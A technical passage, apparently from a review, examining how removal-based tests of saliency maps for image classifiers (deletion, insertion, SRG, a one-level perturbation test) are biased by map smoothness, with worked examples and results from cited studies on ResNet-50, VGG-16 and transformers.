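Removing the top four pixels of the fine layer takes out pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7, leaving four separate holes. Removing the top four of the sum takes out pixels 1 to 4, leaving a single hole. After two removals, however, the sum also leaves two separate holes, at pixels 1 and 3, because the coarse layer is flat across pixels 1 to 4 and the fine layer determines their order.

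With more layers, the fine detail tends to average out. Suppose each layer's map is the sum of a coarse pattern shared by all layers, with variance C, and some detail of its own, with variance N. If the details of any two layers have correlation ρ, the average of L maps has variance

C + N·[1 + (L − 1)ρ]/L.

Averaging maps over layers leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the detail. When C = N, detail makes up half the variance of a single-layer map. In the average of 13 layers, it makes up only 7% if the details are uncorrelated, but 26% if their correlation is ρ = 0.3, because correlated details reinforce each other.

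The noise in different layers' maps is likely to be somewhat correlated, because the gradient at an early layer has passed through all the layers above it. If one of those layers adds a regular pattern of noise, the maps of many earlier layers may contain it too. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this problem in LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that combines shallow and deep layers and accumulates the noise of their gradients.

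### Results with shuffled maps

Shuffled sums had higher removal scores than shuffled single-layer maps in both networks and both removal orders. Grabska-Barwińska attributes this to the coarse top layer, which makes every sum that includes it smoother.

The single-layer maps behaved differently in the two networks. With shuffled maps from any layer of VGG-16, the decision flipped after about 10% of the signal was removed. VGG-16's grids range from 224 × 224 to 14 × 14, and the longest possible border is 17 times longer in the largest grid than in the smallest, yet the score hardly changed. The number of cells therefore doesn't determine the artefact by itself.

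In ResNet-50, the score depended strongly on depth. The 7 × 7 maps of layers 14–17 disturbed the classifier least, and the artefact grew in steps towards the input as the grids became finer. The score also had local minima at layers 3, 7 and 13, each just before a down-sampling step, where the network reduces the size of its grids. Only layer 1 came just before such a step without having a minimum. Layers 3, 7 and 13 each have the same grid as the layer before them, so something other than resolution must have roughened their maps.

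The same three layers, 3, 7 and 13, stood out when Grabska-Barwińska used each image's own maps and removed the most important pixels first. An early flip counts as a success in that order, so without the correction these layers looked better than their neighbours. A developer who relied on this score alone could pick a layer because of its noise.

### Results with the images' own maps

In VGG-16, the sum of the top three layers already beat the FullGrad baseline. Adding more layers improved both δe₋ (p < 10⁻⁵) and e₋ (p < 10⁻¹⁰). With all the convolutional layers, Grabska-Barwińska could remove 15% more of the signal before the decision flipped than with shuffled sums when she started from the least important pixels. When she started from the most important pixels, she had to remove 8% less to flip the decision.

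Adding the input map made both e₋ and δe₋ worse. Although it is only one of 14 maps, it can still reorder individual pixels in regions where the others are nearly flat, as the fine layer does in the eight-pixel example. VGG-16's input map was also less accurate than the plain gradient, so its content may have worsened the scores as much as its texture did.

In ResNet-50, the best single layer was the second from the top. Adding the top layer left δe₋ about the same but raised e₋ (p < 10⁻⁷⁰). Adding further layers lowered both scores slightly, with p < 0.001 once the sum extended to layer 9 or below.

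The gain in ResNet-50 comes mostly from smoothness. If e₋ rises while δe₋ stays the same, the score of the shuffled maps must have risen by about the same amount. A map made for another photograph would therefore have gained just as much, no matter how small the p-value is.

The gain in VGG-16 is harder to dismiss, because δe₋ rose as well, and shuffled sums have the same texture as real ones. Smoothness could still explain part of the gain, since a smoother map can get a larger δe₋ with the same content. The drop after linear resizing shows that such effects can change δe₋ substantially.

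Grabska-Barwińska considers a high e₋ good in itself. She wants a map to be discriminative, which δe₋ measures, and also comprehensive, meaning that removing what it ranks as unimportant disturbs the network as little as possible. She therefore recommends summing maps over the top two layers of ResNet-50 rather than using the best single layer.

This makes sense if someone plans to use the map as a mask, for instance to remove as much background as possible without changing the decision. It doesn't help someone find out whether the classifier relied on the dog or the lawn, because even a map of the wrong photograph can have a high e₋.

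### A test that removes no pixels

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, combined layers of the same two networks but scored the resulting maps with a pointing test, which counts a hit if the map's brightest point lies on the labelled object or within 15 pixels of it. This test does not alter the image, so no perturbation artefact can arise.

Their linear approximation method also sums activity × gradient over the channels. The table shows the method's hit rates on photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with labelled objects. In the difficult photographs, the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present.

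| Map | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 90.2% | 81.9% | 86.4% | 74.5% |
| Equal-weight sum, gain in points | +0.58 | +1.29 | −0.61 | −0.20 |
| Best weighted combination | 91.2% | 83.8% | 86.9% | 77.4% |

The equal-weight sum, which is closest to Grabska-Barwińska's, helped ResNet-50 and slightly hurt VGG-16. But in her removal test, summing all the layers helped VGG-16 and hurt ResNet-50. If summing simply made maps more faithful, the two tests should have agreed better.

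The pointing test depends only on a map's brightest point, while least-important-first removal depends mainly on how the map ranks the background. Summing over layers could therefore improve the background ranking for VGG-16 without moving the brightest point. Rebuffi and colleagues also score maps against human labels, which may not match what the network used. Their results make it less likely that VGG-16's gain is entirely real, but they don't rule it out.

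When maps were summed over layers, weights that grow steadily with depth raised VGG-16's hit rate on difficult photographs by 2.22 points, while equal weights lowered it by 0.20. Rebuffi and colleagues found that features become less specific to a class towards the input, so an early layer may add detail but not much evidence for the class in question.

### Striding or max-pooling

Grabska-Barwińska suspects that ResNet-50's minima come from how the network shrinks its grids. Unlike VGG-16, ResNet-50 uses max-pooling only after layer 1 and otherwise relies on striding, which moves the filter two positions at a time. Of the layers before a down-sampling step, only layer 1 has no minimum. This pattern within ResNet-50 is better evidence than the comparison with VGG-16, since the two networks also differ in batch normalisation, skip connections and grid sizes.

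Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) show in *Smooth Deep Saliency* how striding creates a pattern in the gradient. When a 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves two pixels at a time across an image of ones, each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 for three pixels in every 2 × 2 block and −1 for the fourth. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, and the gradient there would be their sum, 2.

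In the extreme case, a 1 × 1 filter with a stride of two reads a quarter of the positions, always on the same grid, and passes no gradient to the other three quarters. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that ResNet-50 contains such filters.

Max-pooling also produces gaps in the gradient. If a block contains the values 3, 1, 0 and 2, max-pooling outputs 3 and sends the entire gradient back to that position, so the other three positions get zero. Average-pooling would send a quarter of the gradient to each position.

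Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, name max-pooling as a main source of high frequencies in gradients. They recorded the gradient at every layer of a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, computed its average strength at each frequency, and fitted a straight line to the result. A shallower downward slope means relatively more power at high frequencies.

The gradient's high-frequency power jumped at each down-sampling step on the way back to the input, and images of the gradient showed a checkerboard. An untrained ResNet-50 had a similar profile, so the pattern comes mainly from the architecture. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced the usual down-sampling with average-pooling, the high frequencies became much weaker.

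The ResNet-50 experiment replaced both max-pooling and strided convolutions, so its result can't separate their effects. The variant used, ResNet50V2, may also have max-pooling in more places than Grabska-Barwińska's network, which had it only after the first layer. The VGG-16 experiment is cleaner because that network has no strided convolutions. Max-pooling added high frequencies, which the convolutions between pooling steps smoothed out again, while average-pooling reduced high frequencies.

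They also varied the stride of VGG-16's max-pooling. A stride of 1, which leaves the grid at full size, added less high-frequency power than a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference. So skipping positions contributes to the noise even with max-pooling.

Grabska-Barwińska measured how finished saliency maps affect a decision, whereas Muzellec and colleagues measured the frequencies of the gradient. This may explain why the two papers seem to give opposite advice about max-pooling, which Grabska-Barwińska recommends to make networks easier to interpret. Several steps separate the gradient from a finished map's effect on the decision, and the sum over channels may be the most important.

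With max-pooling, the position that receives the gradient depends on the image and the channel. It may be the top left of a block in one channel and the bottom right in another, so summing over hundreds of channels fills many of the gaps. If all n channels contributed equally and their positions were independent, the total would vary from cell to cell by about √(3/n) of its mean, or 22% for 64 channels and 8% for 512. Real channels often respond to the same edges, so the true variation is probably larger. Summing can't fill the gaps left by a strided 1 × 1 filter, because the same three quarters of each block are empty in every channel.

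This would explain why max-pooling can roughen a gradient without producing minima in Grabska-Barwińska's test. Settling the matter would require replacing only the strided convolutions of one network with max-pooling, retraining it, and repeating the removal test with shuffled maps. Neither paper reports this experiment. On the present evidence, max-pooling is better than striding alone for maps from hidden layers, and average-pooling is probably better than both. Developers would have to weigh that against accuracy. Auditors can't use this advice because they have to explain the classifier as it is.

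### Hidden-layer maps without the checkerboard

Herdt and colleagues tried three ways to remove the pattern from existing networks. One replaces each strided convolution after the first with a small substitute, consisting of two ordinary convolutions with a smooth down-sampling step between them, and trains it to reproduce the original output. Another, the backward hook, averages four slightly shifted copies of the gradient and does not change the network's predictions. The third, the forward hook, averages four shifted runs of the convolution.

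The substitute changed ResNet-50's accuracy only slightly, from 76.15% to 76.05%. The forward hook lowered it to 73.00%, and ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 73.29% to 53.25%. All three made the maps smoother. For DeepLift, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image, they reduced total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring values, by 10.5% to 17.2% on average.

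The backward hook gives the clearest comparison because it changes the map but not the classifier. On the ImageNet networks, its smoother maps scored 0.84% better than the original maps on insertion but 16.2% worse on deletion.

Part of the checkerboard may be faithful, since strided filters give some positions more weight than others. Averaging the gradient over neighbouring positions makes the map easier to look at, but it also assigns importance to values that the filter never used, so the map describes a slightly different computation.

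The best layer also depended on the test. For DeepLift on ResNet-50, the best insertion score (0.706) came from the third of the network's four stages (a 14 × 14 grid), in the version with substitutes. The best deletion score (0.044) came from the first stage (56 × 56) of the original network. Grad-CAM, at the last layer, scored 0.684 on insertion, which is nearly as good, and 0.147 on deletion, which is much worse. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients instead did best at the input layer on both tests, which fits the low sensitivity of such networks to fine patterns.

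### Other ways of combining layers

Many later methods also combine layers, but they choose and weight them differently. In *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019) take a map from the last layer at each of ResNet-50's five grid sizes, enlarge the maps, and form a weighted average that can favour later layers. All five layers come just before down-sampling, where Grabska-Barwińska found her minima. But Mundhenk and colleagues compute each map from the activities alone, so the checkerboard in the gradient can't affect it.

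*Winsor-CAM* (2025) applies Grad-CAM at every convolutional layer and weights each map by the layer's importance. The user can set a limit on extreme weights. *Combi-CAM* (2026) uses the last convolutional layer of each of the 32 blocks of EfficientNet-B4, in a network that predicts where a photograph was taken. Both methods use several layers to add detail that the last layer lacks.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain that because Grad-CAM uses average gradients, a channel gets the same weight on a dog as on a cat beside it. Channels in an early layer respond to edges and colours on both animals, so the map can't separate them. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM at most layers pointed to the object less often than a fixed guess at the image centre. The best weighted combination of VGG-16's Grad-CAM maps had a hit rate of 80.6%, compared with 86.6% for the last layer alone. Early Grad-CAM layers can therefore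 change a map's texture without adding evidence about the class.

RefineCAM, the method in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026), multiplies the enlarged map of a shallow layer by the maps of selected deeper layers instead of adding them. A pixel keeps a high value only if its value is high in all these maps, whereas in a sum one high value can make up for several low ones. Any region that is zero in even one deep layer's map is also zero in the product, which can leave a large background of tied pixels.

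The RefineCAM evaluation scored maps with ARCC, which combines a removal test in both orders with measures of how compact and how stable a map is. Across three convolutional networks, RefineCAM improved the score in 12 of 15 combinations of network and method. On ResNet-18, for example, Grad-CAM++ rose from 0.37 to 0.51. All three losses involved Guided Grad-CAM, which adds pixel-level gradients. The baseline was always the map from the shallowest layer, so these gains don't show that a product of maps beats the usual map from the last layer.

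Domeniconi and colleagues also found that plain multiplication usually scored higher on ARCC than the geometric mean, for instance 0.63 to 0.57 for Grad-CAM++. The geometric mean is a root of the product, so both rank the pixels in the same order and must get the same result in the removal part of ARCC. The difference can come only from the compactness and stability parts. When a paper reports a combined score for a new map, it is worth checking which parts of the score could account for the difference.

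Jalwana and colleagues avoid the early layers. Their method feeds the network several enlarged copies of the image, up to about 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, and averages the last layer's activities and gradients over them. At that size, the last grid of a ResNet has about 31 × 31 cells instead of 7 × 7. The map gains detail from a layer that is specific to the class, and averaging reduces the noise. However, the map partly explains the network's response to enlarged photographs, which may differ from its response to the original.

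### Layers in transformers

A standard vision transformer keeps the same grid in every layer, with 14 × 14 positions for patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It has nothing equivalent to ResNet-50's steps. Summing maps over its layers can average out unrelated detail, but it can't combine coarse maps with fine ones.

Muzellec and colleagues found that removing high frequencies from the gradient helped a vision transformer less than convolutional networks, which they attribute to the transformer's lack of pooling and striding. But the transformer still has one strided step, because cutting an image into patches is equivalent to applying a 16 × 16 filter with a stride of 16. Each pixel is therefore covered by only one position in each filter, as in the 2 × 2 example. As a result, a gradient map at the input can contain a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, even though maps from the later layers lack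 this source of noise.

Swin-Tiny, one of the networks that Domeniconi and colleagues tested, is a transformer that merges patches, so its grids shrink from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, has the same sequence of grids. RefineCAM improved four of five methods on ConvNeXt-Tiny but only one of five on Swin-Tiny, where Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.15 to 0.07. Evidently, combining coarse and fine layers does not ensure a better score.

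Combining layers also requires that a position deep in the network still corresponds to the same part of the image. Grabska-Barwińska considers this essential and attributes it to local connections, where each unit receives input only from its neighbourhood. Self-attention can move information between distant patches, so this correspondence may be weaker in transformers. But Swin-Tiny limits attention to small windows, so this is only a possible explanation for its poor results.

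## Why the two removal orders reward opposite kinds of map

A smoother pattern delays the decision flip in both removal orders. Smoothness therefore improves a map's score in least-important-first removal and worsens it in most-important-first removal, even if the map's content stays the same.

### The direction of the bias

Take again the simplified classifier whose top class leads by 1 point. For each unit of e, it loses i points of this lead through missing evidence and a points through texture, so the decision flips at

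e = 1/(a + i).

Since a is in the denominator, a smoother map (smaller a) gives a larger e for any value of i. For a good map, i is small when the least important pixels are removed first and large when the most important are removed first. To compare two maps that rank the evidence equally well, we can set i to 1 in the first case and 5 in the second.

| | Smooth map, a = 1 | Rough map, a = 7 | Better score |
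|---|---|---|---|
| e₋ (i = 1, higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.125 | Smooth |
| e₊ (i = 5, lower is better) | 0.167 | 0.083 | Rough |

The difference in texture changes e₋ by 0.375 but e₊ by only 0.083. When the removed pixels hold little evidence, texture causes most of the damage, so the bias is larger in least-important-first removal.

The table applies to a classifier that reacts more to fine patterns than to smooth ones. For an adversarially trained network, which often reacts more to smooth patterns, the rough map would score better in the first row and the smooth map in the second.

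### Deletion and insertion

After the same number of steps, the deletion and insertion images each have infill where the other has photograph, so the border between photograph and infill is the same in both.

Suppose a smooth map and a rough map would both score 0.20 on deletion and 0.60 on insertion if the borders between removed and kept pixels had no effect, but these borders lower the classifier's probability by an average of 0.02 for the smooth map and 0.08 for the rough one. The smooth map scores 0.18 on deletion and 0.58 on insertion, and the rough map scores 0.12 and 0.52. Lower is better on deletion and higher is better on insertion, so the rough map does better by 0.06 on deletion and worse by 0.06 on insertion.

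Real scores won't be this symmetrical, because a blurred canvas makes the borders fainter in insertion and a probability already close to zero can't fall much further. But for ordinary classifiers and plain infills, deletion should still favour scattered maps and insertion should favour smooth ones.

The results for Integrated Gradients in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* fit this account, because the class score fell steeply at first and then levelled off. A test that stops after removing a tenth of the pixels would therefore make Integrated Gradients look better than one that continues to the end.

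### The two orders on VGG-16

On VGG-16, Grabska-Barwińska found that e₊ was about 4% for every map, while e₋ ranged from about 20% to 40%. In squared signal, that is about 8% of the image for e₊ and between 36% and 64% for e₋.

All the methods look equally good on e₊ alone, even though their maps can flip the decision for different reasons. A rough map with mediocre content can flip it at 4% because of its texture, while a smooth map with good content can do so by removing the evidence. Comparing maps with shuffled versions helps to distinguish these cases. For the sum over all convolutional layers, the gain over shuffled sums was 8 points in this order, so the shuffled sums must have needed about 12% to flip the decision. In the other order, the gain was 15 points.

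After this correction, the two orders gave similar rankings of the maps, and the effect was about twice as large in least-important-first removal. The simplified model also predicts a larger effect in that order.

Texture doesn't explain every irregularity in e₊, though. VGG-16's single-layer maps scored unusually well at layers 4, 7 and 12, much as ResNet-50's did just before its down-sampling steps. But VGG-16's shuffled maps from layers 4 and 7 seemed to disturb the network less than those from neighbouring layers, at least when the least important pixels were removed first, so the peaks at those two layers probably have another cause.

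### Subtracting one order from the other

If smoothness raises both scores, subtracting one from the other might cancel its effect. Grabska-Barwińska defines

eΔ = e₋ − e₊,

which is large for a good map because e₋ should be high and e₊ low. Write each score as a content effect c plus a texture effect t. Then

eΔ = (c₋ − c₊) + (t₋ − t₊).

The texture effect cancels only if it is the same in both orders. Shuffled maps can test this. Their content is unrelated to the image, so c₋ and c₊ should be about equal, and any remaining difference must come from t₋ − t₊.

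With shuffled maps, eΔ was nonzero in both networks and varied from layer to layer. One likely reason is that the same map can leave compact holes in one removal order and speckle in the other. Centred subjects may also contribute, since they push the scores of shuffled maps in opposite directions in the two orders.

The subtraction did remove part of the artefact. ResNet-50's dips before its down-sampling steps were similar in both orders, so they disappeared from eΔ. Grabska-Barwińska therefore recommends eΔ over e₋ where possible, and also recommends correcting it with shuffled maps. The corrected version, δeΔ, adds the two effects, so 15 and 8 points become about 23. It also lowered some p-values by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Her main results use e₋ only because it is simpler to describe, and she reports that the choice made no qualitative difference.

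Even if eΔ were exactly zero for shuffled maps, it could still favour smooth maps. If shuffled maps in the simplified model lose evidence at the same rate in both removal orders, their eΔ is zero for any texture. The images' own maps still score 0.50 − 0.167 = 0.333 if they are smooth and 0.125 − 0.083 = 0.042 if they are rough. The smooth map's score is eight times as high, even though both maps have the same content.

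Something similar probably happened in VGG-16. Because e₊ was about 4% for every method, eΔ was roughly e₋ minus a constant. It therefore ranked the methods almost as e₋ did and kept most of e₋'s bias toward smooth maps.

### The area between the two curves

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, also combine the two orders, but they use areas under the probability curve instead of decision flips. Their symmetric relevance gain, or SRG, is

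SRG = (area, least important first) − (area, most important first).

A random order scores zero, and the maximum is 1. In the invented example above, the smooth and rough maps would both get 0.40, because the borders lower each map's two areas by the same amount. This is an advantage over eΔ, because the full areas cover every pair of complementary images, whereas the two decision flips usually come at very different points.

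Blücher and colleagues designed SRG to solve a different problem, which is that the infill limits how much a map can improve on random removal in each order. Let R be the area under the curve when pixels are removed in random order. In most-important-first removal, a map can improve on random by at most R, because the area can't fall below zero. In least-important-first removal, it can improve by at most 1 − R. If an infill is so disruptive that R is 0.1, even a perfect map can beat random by only 0.1 in most-important-first removal, so good maps are hard to tell from bad ones.

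Their results support this. They tested several saliency methods on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 set-ups, combining five infills, four sizes of removed region and two versions of ResNet-50. As R rose, the methods' curves moved further apart in most-important-first removal (a correlation of 0.88) and closer together in least-important-first removal (−0.92). Where R was low, random removal beat established methods in both orders.

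When pixels from a random training photograph replaced the removed pixels, Integrated Gradients ranked first of three methods in most-important-first removal and last in least-important-first removal. The two ranks swapped when a generative model filled the gaps instead. With each infill, the method ranked first in the order that left less room for improvement, so its first places are weak evidence in its favour.

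Across the 40 set-ups, most-important-first removal produced 17 different rankings of the methods and least-important-first removal produced 23. SRG produced only 7, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Scores also varied less with SRG. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, the standard deviation was about 0.11 with either removal order alone and 0.02 with SRG.

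In their final comparison, Blücher and colleagues divided each image into 25 regions. Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of other regions, scored highest at 0.47. LRP scored 0.35, the plain gradient 0.25, Integrated Gradients 0.23 and gradient × input 0.05. Taking absolute values raised the gradient × input score to 0.19, so much of its poor result came from the treatment of negative values.

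This consistency is good evidence that rankings by SRG depend less on the infill, but the comparison behind it hardly tests whether SRG treats smooth and speckled maps equally. Blücher and colleagues averaged each map's scores within regions and removed whole regions, so speckle finer than a region can't affect the result. With 25 regions, each covers about 2,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, and even with 5,000 regions each covers about ten. The comparison also includes no coarse map like Grad-CAM's.

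The experiments also showed an exception to the usual direction of the bias. Smaller regions made random removal more disruptive with plain infills, as expected, but less disruptive with infills that reconstruct a gap from its surroundings, because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. In a test with reconstructive infills, a scattered map may therefore do less damage than a compact one, which would reverse the texture that each removal order favours.

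### Rankings that change from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, compared the two orders on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a small convolutional network. They removed up to 100 single pixels, about a tenth of each image. They tested four saliency methods and an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network.

The two orders gave nearly opposite rankings. In most-important-first removal, gradient × input came first with a mean-colour infill, and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, came first with random colours. In least-important-first removal, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did best with both infills, and gradient × input came last.

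Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an edge detector gives low scores to large, flat areas, and painting these in the mean colour removes little information. Removing such areas also leaves compact holes, so smoothness may have helped. The second, unrelated to texture, is that gradient × input and SHAP give signed values, and the test removed the most negative pixels first instead of those closest to zero. The most negative pixels count against the class, so they aren't irrelevant. On the 1,600 images that the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods beat random removal after all. Grabska-Barwińska avoids the sign problem by taking absolute values.

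To measure how well the rankings agreed from image to image, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, for most-important-first removal, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. In least-important-first removal, alpha ranged from 0.05 to 0.28.

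The averages are still informative when alpha is low, because with 10,000 images the confidence intervals around the mean scores were narrow. But a method that scores better on average may score worse on any particular image, so an auditor can't rely on the average to choose a map for one disputed decision.

Across images, the falls in class score under the two orders were positively correlated for all five methods, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. If both orders measured faithfulness, the correlation would be negative, because images with a large fall in most-important-first removal should show a small fall in the other order. One cause of the problem is probably that some images lose their class score easily whichever pixels are missing, which raises the fall in both orders. The 2021 follow-up to Grabska-Barwińska's paper found the same pattern with random orders on VGG-16.

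Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration, since they tested only one network. Later work has found similar instability elsewhere. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) moved LRP from last to first among three methods on handwritten digits by changing only the infill, from noise to blur. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) also uses Krippendorff's alpha, and proposes training the classifier differently to make the rankings more reliable.

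### Sixteen maps on fifteen dataset–network pairs

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) made the broadest comparison of deletion and insertion in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*. They tested 14 saliency methods and two baselines that ignore the network (uniform random noise and an edge detector). They used five convolutional networks on each of three datasets: ImageNet, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays.

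The table lists the paper's average scores, with the best deletion score at the top. Insertion is least-important-first removal in reverse, so subtracting deletion from insertion on a black canvas gives SRG with a black infill and single pixels. The last column gives the scores on the paper's own test, which changes each pixel by a single brightness level.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion, black canvas | Insertion, blurred canvas | Insertion (black) minus deletion | One-level test |
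|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.266 | 0.521 | 0.758 | 0.255 | 0.454 |
| ReciproCAM | 0.273 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.435 | 0.495 |
| Input gradient | 0.293 | 0.371 | 0.638 | 0.078 | 0.544 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.505 | 0.697 | 0.211 | 0.452 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.295 | 0.532 | 0.712 | 0.237 | 0.488 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.295 | 0.561 | 0.707 | 0.266 | 0.562 |
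| **Uniform noise** | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.528 | 0.000 | 0.281 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.310 | 0.694 | 0.786 | 0.384 | 0.477 |
| PolyCAM, version m | 0.315 | 0.532 | 0.720 | 0.217 | 0.430 |
| PolyCAM, version p | 0.318 | 0.542 | 0.720 | 0.224 | 0.438 |
| PolyCAM, version pm | 0.320 | 0.546 | 0.724 | 0.226 | 0.440 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.321 | 0.679 | 0.772 | 0.358 | 0.496 |
| **Edge detector** | 0.332 | 0.401 | 0.564 | 0.069 | 0.315 |
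| LayerCAM | 0.337 | 0.666 | 0.766 | 0.329 | 0.494 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.337 | 0.661 | 0.764 | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.427 | 0.598 | 0.708 | 0.171 | 0.441 |

On deletion, uniform noise beats Grad-CAM and seven of its relatives. All five methods that compute gradients at the pixels beat noise, and so does ReciproCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM. The gap between noise and Grad-CAM is 0.008, far less than the variation across dataset–network pairs, so it means little by itself. The ranking matters more, because noise falls between most of the coarse maps and the fine-grained ones.

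Insertion on a black canvas reverses this. The input gradient scores 0.371, the lowest of any real method and below the edge detector, while Grad-CAM scores 0.694. Both results go in the direction that the shared-border argument predicts. Texture can't explain everything, however. ReciproCAM does well on both tests, and the three PolyCAM versions, which aim for high resolution, do worse than Grad-CAM on both, so some of the differences are probably real rather than artefacts of the test.

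Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives noise a score of zero and the edge detector a score just above that, so the combined metric passes a check that deletion fails. But insertion scores vary about twice as much as deletion scores among the 14 methods, so they mostly determine the difference. The top five methods, all from the Grad-CAM family, rank in the same order as on insertion alone. If their smoothness gives them an advantage on insertion, the subtraction may not remove all of it.

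### Undoing a one-level change

Nieradzik and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to large pixel changes, which take the image too far from the training data. Their alternative starts from a barely visible adversarial perturbation:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, a number that rises as the probability of the correct class falls, with respect to every pixel value.
2. Add one brightness level out of 255 where the gradient is positive, and subtract one where it is negative.
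3. Leave out the image if this doesn't change the classifier's decision.
4. Restore the original pixels in the map's order, most important first, and record the probability of the class.
5. Compute the area under the curve, where a larger area is better.

Restored and altered pixels differ by only one level at their border, whereas blacking out a mid-grey pixel creates a step of about 128 levels. The outline of the region should therefore matter much less than in deletion or insertion.

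The next table compares the four tests. The first two columns count the dataset–network pairs, out of 15, in which the baselines ranked where they should. Kendall's τ measures how well the rankings agree across pairs, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The last column gives the share of steps in which the probability moved in the expected direction or stayed the same.

| Test | Edge detector second to last | Noise last | Kendall's τ | Steps in the expected direction |
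|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 | 2 | 0.236 | 64.8% |
| Insertion, black canvas | 4 | 11 | 0.353 | 67.1% |
| Insertion, blurred canvas | 12 | 12 | 0.432 | 65.4% |
| One-level test | 15 | 15 | 0.466 | 96.7% |

A noise baseline is harder to beat on deletion than on insertion. Noise is the roughest possible map, so it should score near the bottom on insertion because of its texture alone. A smooth map with irrelevant content, such as a Grad-CAM map computed for another photograph, would be a harder baseline to beat on insertion.

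The baselines may also inflate the agreement between rankings. The 16 maps form 120 pairs, and the 29 pairs that include noise or the edge detector always come out in the same order in the one-level test. If Nieradzik and colleagues included the baselines when they computed τ, as seems likely from their tables, the agreement among the 14 real methods is only about 0.30.

In the one-level test, averaged over the networks, SmoothGrad ranked first and the input gradient second on all three datasets. ReciproCAM ranked third on ImageNet and the pet photographs, and Integrated Gradients ranked third on the chest X-rays. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best map available, and suggest ReciproCAM or Grad-CAM++ where noise in the map is a problem.

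### Does a gradient-built test favour gradient maps?

For small changes, restoring pixel value k lowers the loss by about |g_k|/255, where g_k is the gradient of the loss at that value. No order therefore lowers the loss faster than restoring the pixels with the largest gradients, by absolute value, first. Suppose that restoring three pixels adds 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to a probability that starts at 0.40. In that order, the probability rises to 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, and the area under its curve is 0.73. In the reverse order, it rises to 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90, and the area is 0.57.

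An input-gradient map has almost exactly that ranking. With the usual loss, −log p, the gradient of the loss is proportional to the gradient of the class probability p, so the two gradients rank the pixels identically. To first order, the test therefore measures how closely a map resembles the input gradient.

The scores fit this prediction. SmoothGrad (0.562) and the input gradient (0.544), which rank pixels by the size of the gradient at or near the image, lead the next-best method (0.496). On insertion with a blurred canvas, SmoothGrad ranks twelfth of the 14 methods and the input gradient ranks last. SmoothGrad's small lead over the input gradient suggests that the first-order formula isn't exact, because the gradient changes somewhat as the pixels return to their original values.

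The advantage is specific to maps of local sensitivity and doesn't extend to every method that uses gradients. Integrated Gradients and its two variants weight the gradients by how much each pixel changes along a path from a reference image, which gives a different ranking. They scored between 0.452 and 0.488, no better than the Grad-CAM family.

Two of the paper's checks can't rule out this circularity. The high share of steps in the expected direction follows from the design, since restoring almost any pixel, even one picked by a random map, partly undoes the attack. Nieradzik and colleagues also repeated the experiments with projected gradient descent, a stronger attack that takes several gradient steps. It fooled the networks on 100% of the chest X-rays, up from 95.8%, and left the ranking unchanged, but it also follows the gradient.

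Shuffled maps wouldn't reveal the problem either. A gradient map from another photograph doesn't follow the gradient of the image being tested, so subtracting its score would leave the advantage in place. A stricter check would compute the perturbation on a second network and use it only if it also changes the first network's decision. Nieradzik and colleagues advise against attacks that don't use the gradient, because these may make the image less like a real photograph.

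The same pixels can also rank differently under small and large changes. In the earlier two-pixel classifier, blacking out the pixel with the smaller gradient had the larger effect. An auditor could reasonably use the one-level test to find where a classifier is vulnerable to tiny changes, but would need a test that removes the lawn to find out whether the classifier would still recognise the dog without it.

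## Whether smoothing improves an explanation or only its score

Filtering the fine detail out of a gradient-based saliency map usually raises its removal score. The detail may have been noise unrelated to the classifier's decision, in which case the smoother map ranks the pixels better. Or the ranking may be no better, and the score may rise only because pixels are now removed in compact patches, which disturbs an ordinary classifier less.

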